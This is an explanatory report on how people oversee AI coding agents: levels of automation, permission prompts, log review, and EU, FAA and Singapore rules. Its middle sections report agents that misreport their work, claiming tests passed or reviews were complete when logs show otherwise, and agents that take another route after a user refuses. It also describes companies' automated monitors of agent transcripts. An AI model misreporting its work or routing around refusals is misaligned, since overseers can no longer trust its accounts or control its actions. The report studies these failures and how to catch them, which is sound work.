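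Above all, Anthropic's records don't show whether users were following the work during turns they didn't interrupt, which made up more than 90% of turns even among experienced users. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to intervene, although the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026.

Letting agents act without approval has since become more common. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August the company began making "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, an automated check allows or blocks each action, and a blocked agent usually tries something safer or asks the user. Many people will therefore move from level 5 to level 7 or above without choosing to.

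A single session can combine features of three levels of automation. The agent ends the session with a message about what it did (level 7), but it decides which actions to mention (level 9), and the software logs every action for anyone who opens the log (level 8).

Much less is known about agents outside programming. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About half of the actions were in software engineering. It estimated that 73% of the actions had some human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These estimates are rough because an AI model judged each action separately, often without seeing the rest of the system. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their files, so checking an agent's work afterwards is safer for them than for someone whose agent sends emails or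 payments.

### A log has to be opened and understood

When an agent keeps an activity log, as at Feng and colleagues' observer level, a person asks for a report by opening the log. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners, and two-thirds said they checked an agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps. However, 42.1% sometimes skipped reading the reasoning or cut their reading short because they lacked time, were tired or had too much to read. One interviewee said that following it closely would turn them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Still, 57.9% wanted logs that would stay available. People may want a record that they intend to read only if something goes wrong.

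People who open an agent's record can't always use it. One interviewee saw the agent's reasoning disappear as soon as the final answer arrived, and another found the history of operations hard to check. A third couldn't follow the sub-agents, which are agents that handle parts of a task for a main agent. These problems limit what users can learn from a level 8 system, even when they ask in good time.

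The companies that build agents face the same problem on a much larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about their internal agents. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. After further automated filtering, people read about 50, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of internal coding work go forward for review. The companies chose what to publish and measured it differently, so the figures don't show which company checks more.

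Reading only a small share isn't necessarily a problem. NASA's engineers also left most of Deep Space 1's data unread and relied on a tone that signaled when to look. If Anthropic's filters work well, the 50 transcripts could include the week's most serious cases. But a person who reads only what a monitor selects won't find what it missed unless somebody also reads a random sample.

### More thought or fewer interruptions

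Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents become worse at it. They approve by habit, and because the agent now does the work, they get less practice and become worse at recognising mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Human oversight of AI agents may create a feedback loop. Developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will reward summaries written in that style, which make the next overseer even less likely to look closely.

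Much of the evidence cited is indirect. It includes research on lost skills and reduced critical thinking, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing essays is a different job from supervising an agent. Nobody has yet measured the predicted feedback loop. The first part of the argument, that people approve by habit, has much stronger support.

Mitchell and colleagues want systems that keep the overseer thinking. A person might record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or review a batch of related changes together. Employers could rotate staff, have them do some of the work without AI, and plant known errors to see whether they notice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs help but still depend on the attention that a tired overseer lacks, and that an explanation can itself be wrong. They also argue that adapting to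 agents differs from adapting to search engines, because users have to authorise actions in the middle of a changing plan instead of judging a page of results.

Anthropic recognizes the same fatigue and concludes that agents should ask for permission less often. Its users approve 97% of requests to take a single action. That could mean that 97% of the actions are safe, so the company ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command.

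| Who stopped the dangerous command | Testers' sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if approving becomes a habit. Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands.

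The testers had none of their own work at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, also sells the product. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

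Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it, and Anthropic's users already behave differently when the decision is larger. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests for single actions. The positions differ mainly on what happens to the attention that auto mode frees. If users spend it reviewing plans and results, they may oversee the agent better than before. If they turn to other work, they have moved from level 5 to level 8 and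 have even less reason than before to open the log.

Setting limits in advance, as Baum and colleagues recommend, doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules participants wrote beforehand stopped fewer unwanted actions than approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the unwanted actions the agent asked about.

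Users can be left uncertain even after refusing an agent's request. One interviewee turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

### How complete the agents' accounts are

A person who asks an agent what it did still needs a true and complete answer. The software around the agent logs its actions, but the agent writes the final message itself, and most users read that message first.

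Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final message with the log in 5,115 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They measured how much each message left out:

omission = 1 − (actions the message refers to ÷ actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so a message referred to about one action in eleven. When an AI model was given only the message and asked to list the types of action the agent had taken, its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

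Both figures largely reflect how short the messages are. A typical session had 59 actions and a message with four claims. A reader who correctly recovered four actions would score only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or about 0.13. Readers are unlikely to want a message that lists all 59 steps, since most of them may be routine.

It matters more which actions the message covers. When an agent had departed from its original plan, the sequence of steps in its message tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done. A user would most need the log in these cases, but would have little reason to open it because the message matched the plan. Some messages also described results that the agent had never checked. In one, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run.

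Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how often such claims were unsupported, but the judgments of the AI model they used matched a human reader's on only 56% of a sample. They reported the model's result but drew no conclusions from it.

### How often the accounts are wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had people check agents' reports of their work. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat and took one suitable report from each where they could, for a total of 435. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and record of actions, and another verified the result. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported.

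In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. Most of these agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user never received it. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version.

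In these cases, asking again worked, and the typical problem took three more messages from the user to settle. But Yang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent conceded, so their data can't be used to estimate how often an agent repeats a false answer or how many errors users never challenge. The sessions also come from volunteers working on public projects, and companies with stricter procedures may get different results.

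In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test closer to questioning a level 8 system, because they instructed the agent to explain what its review had covered. They gave 12 AI models five jobs that each required reviewing a set of files, such as checking a payment program for security problems. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file.

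| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed some files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed some files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed some files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents gave a misleading account in 622 of the 774 incomplete runs, or 80.4%. The rate ranged from 59% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

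These were long jobs with many chances to skip something, and an AI model classified the accounts. Agents did better on smaller jobs in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which tested 14 combinations of model and software on small programs, each with a shortcut that looked like finished work. Over 12 runs each, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut.

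*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures that users reported, gives a lower figure for a different reason. Agents misdescribed their own actions in 679 cases, or 10.3% of complaints, not of tasks, and users can complain only about the false accounts they detect. None of these studies measures how likely an agent is to answer a particular question falsely, but together they show that it is unsafe to treat a confident summary as proof that the work is complete.

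Software can help compare an agent's report with its log. Yang and colleagues built a detector on the AI model GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim separately. It caught 87% of the claims the researchers marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%.

Such a detector could warn the user whenever the message doesn't match the log, which would give them a reason to ask. It would be less useful when the log lacks the answer. In one of the sessions, an agent tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but it froze when the user tried it.

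## What standards and laws require a system to tell its overseer

A rule can require a system to volunteer information, to keep it where a person can find it, or only to answer when someone asks. The difference matters because people often don't read logs. A level 8 system can keep good records and answer every question, but it reports only when asked.

### The US aviation standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers reporting in the *Automation* chapter of its 2003 *Human Factors Design Standard*. It revised the standard in 2016, so some details may have changed. In such standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

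The FAA recommends, but does not require, routine feedback. It says automation should keep its user aware "on a continuing basis" of what each function is doing and what results it produces. It calls automation with poor feedback "silent" and warns that it may surprise users and cause coordination failures.

The FAA uses "shall" to mark its rules on reporting failures as mandatory. Designers must make failures "unambiguously obvious to the user", and the system must inform the user of malfunctions, potential failures and declining performance. The FAA reasons that constantly watching for failures can add to the user's workload, while a warning helps the user prepare to take over.

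Some requirements concern only access to information. Users must be able to run a system check on demand and easily reach the data they need. Designers may display a piece of data all the time, let users call it up, or leave it out, depending on what users need.

A level 8 system would break the rules on failures if it disclosed malfunctions only when asked. It could meet them by reporting failures without being asked, even if it didn't announce its successes, which would make it much like the top level of PACT, the British scale for pilots. Its user would still get no report if the automation correctly carried out a mistaken command, as on the Airbus near Strasbourg.

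The FAA also recommends that automation give some sign that it is still monitoring if it runs for long periods without incident. Deep Space 1's "nominal" tone did this. But the FAA also advises against automation interrupting people when they are busy or at a critical moment, so designers can't keep users aware just by sending more messages.

The chapter includes a version of the ten-level scale, in which the third level from the top "informs the user after executing the action only upon user request". The FAA doesn't prohibit any level, but for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it recommends that automation go no further than suggesting an action (level 4). It also requires users to have an active role at every level, because it holds that people can't stay aware of a system's state passively. A user whose only job is to open a log occasionally hardly meets that requirement.

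### The EU AI Act, article by article

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, whereas most regulators elsewhere had issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

The Act's main rules on reporting apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws (Annex I). It can also be high-risk if its intended use is in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice (Annex III). Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The reporting rules would therefore probably not apply to an assistant that rebooks flights,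 however little it reported.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. It doesn't require the system to send the record to anyone. A level 8 system with a proper log would comply, but one that could only describe its past actions in conversation would not.

Article 26 covers "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to its instructions, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider (the company that supplies it) and the authorities. This duty to volunteer information falls on the organisation rather than the system,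 so a risk recorded in the logs may go unreported if nobody reads them.

Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. The Lion Air pilots had not been told about MCAS.

Article 86 gives some of those people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", but only on request and after the decision. Article 86 sets no deadline for asking, so if a person waits seven months, the deployer may have lawfully deleted the log.

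### When the rules apply

Articles 12, 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them with an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
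|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system keeps a log | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | Same |
| 26 | The deployer monitors the system, keeps its logs and reports risks | Same |
| 86 | The deployer explains a decision on request | 2 August 2026 |

So in December 2026, no company has to comply with the first three yet. A provider that sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

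Article 86 of the Act has not been postponed, but it may have little effect yet because the article that defines high-risk systems has been. The exemption for existing systems also covers the organisations that use them as well as the companies that sell them. On that reading, hardly anyone can enforce the right in Article 86 before December 2027. A court might disagree, since the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too but did not.

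### Testing a level 8 system against Article 14

Suppose a university buys a system that assesses applications and sends out offers and rejections by itself. The system logs each decision with reasons and has a stop button, but it sends staff no notifications. An admissions officer is responsible for overseeing it. Data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions about people, but this example concerns only whether the system would satisfy Article 14. The analysis below is an interpretation, not settled law.

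*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the things paraphrased in the table.

| What the officer must be able to do | What the log and stop button provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Past decisions to study | Instructions and training |
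| Monitor it and detect anomalies | Patterns that show up when the officer reads the log | A warning between readings |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Very little | Training, or planted errors as a test |
| Interpret its output correctly | Recorded reasons, if they are accurate and readable | Help with interpreting them |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to find decisions and reverse them | A chance to act before the letter goes out |
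| Intervene or stop it safely | The stop button | A signal that it is time to press it |

If the system decides 200 applications a day and the officer reads the log every Friday evening, a fault that appears on Monday morning could affect 1,000 applicants before anyone sees it. The officer could still reverse the wrong rejections, but by then some applicants may have accepted places elsewhere.

Article 14 arguably permits this arrangement because it never mentions alerts. It requires that people can oversee a system effectively while it is in use, and an admissions season lasts for months, so a weekly review takes place during use. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues, who research human-computer interaction, took a similar view in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), before the text was final. They read the oversight requirement as mandating auditable logs and possibly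 explanations. Baum and Laux's general account of oversight also allows for a weekly audit.

The case against it starts with another part of Article 14, which requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A system that sends rejections without approval would need more oversight than one that only recommends them. The Act's preamble also calls for mechanisms that inform overseers' decisions about "if, when and how to intervene", though a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duties. *Human Oversight*, by engineers at the appliedAI Institute, links the duty to provide a stop control with continuous monitoring, which helps detect conditions that may call for intervention. It counts alerts among the technical means of oversight, but adds that someone must be ready to act on them.

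The stricter reading is more convincing where harm happens quickly or is hard to undo, but it doesn't imply that the university needs a notice about every decision. An alert when the daily rejection rate jumps from 60% to 90% would fill the largest gap in the table, and the officer could still review ordinary decisions through the log. With that alert, the system would no longer report only when asked. For decisions that the university can easily reverse, a scheduled review might be enough without the alert.

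Gardhouse and colleagues, who are legal scholars and policy researchers, raise the more basic objection that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely independently of people. If they are right, settling whether logs satisfy Article 14 may not help much. A lenient reading would make oversight nominal, and a strict one could take away most of the independence that makes an agent useful.

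One provision of the EU AI Act rules out level 8 reporting and in effect requires level 5, approval. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. According to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, this is the only provision in the Act that specifies a number of people.

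Guidelines and technical standards may settle the other cases. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 12, 14 and 26, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already produced its *Human oversight guideline*. Calero Valdez and colleagues suggest that developers and regulators use levels of automation to analyse AI systems. An assessor could tell from the level how much the admissions system does alone, but not necessarily what the officer learns or when.

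### The Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) take a more flexible approach, setting out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents in a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. The companion report is guidance, not law, and the Consensus itself is explicitly "not a policy document". A company faces no fine for ignoring the report, whereas many breaches of the AI Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

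The principle on human oversight is based on the view that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It allows approval at checkpoints, live monitoring, review of actions in batches, and oversight with the help of other AI systems. The organisation chooses among these according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. Batch review could be enough for a level 8 agent if its work were low-risk and easy to undo, but the agent would need a checkpoint before deleting a database. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, whose framework Bengio and colleagues cite, calls for checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies.

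A separate principle, legibility, sets a stricter standard for reporting. Under it, organisations should decide which important decisions an agent flags to its users as they happen. Bengio and colleagues cite a group of Chinese developers that has committed to flagging critical operations this way, because users can't reasonably monitor every step. An agent built this way would use automatic reporting (level 7) for a few important actions and on-request reporting for the rest. The companion report also recommends monitoring that runs independently of the agent's own reports, which would help with the false and incomplete summaries that coding agents sometimes write.

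Bengio and colleagues would let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for a level 8 agent only if someone has looked for failures, for example by checking a random sample of its past actions.
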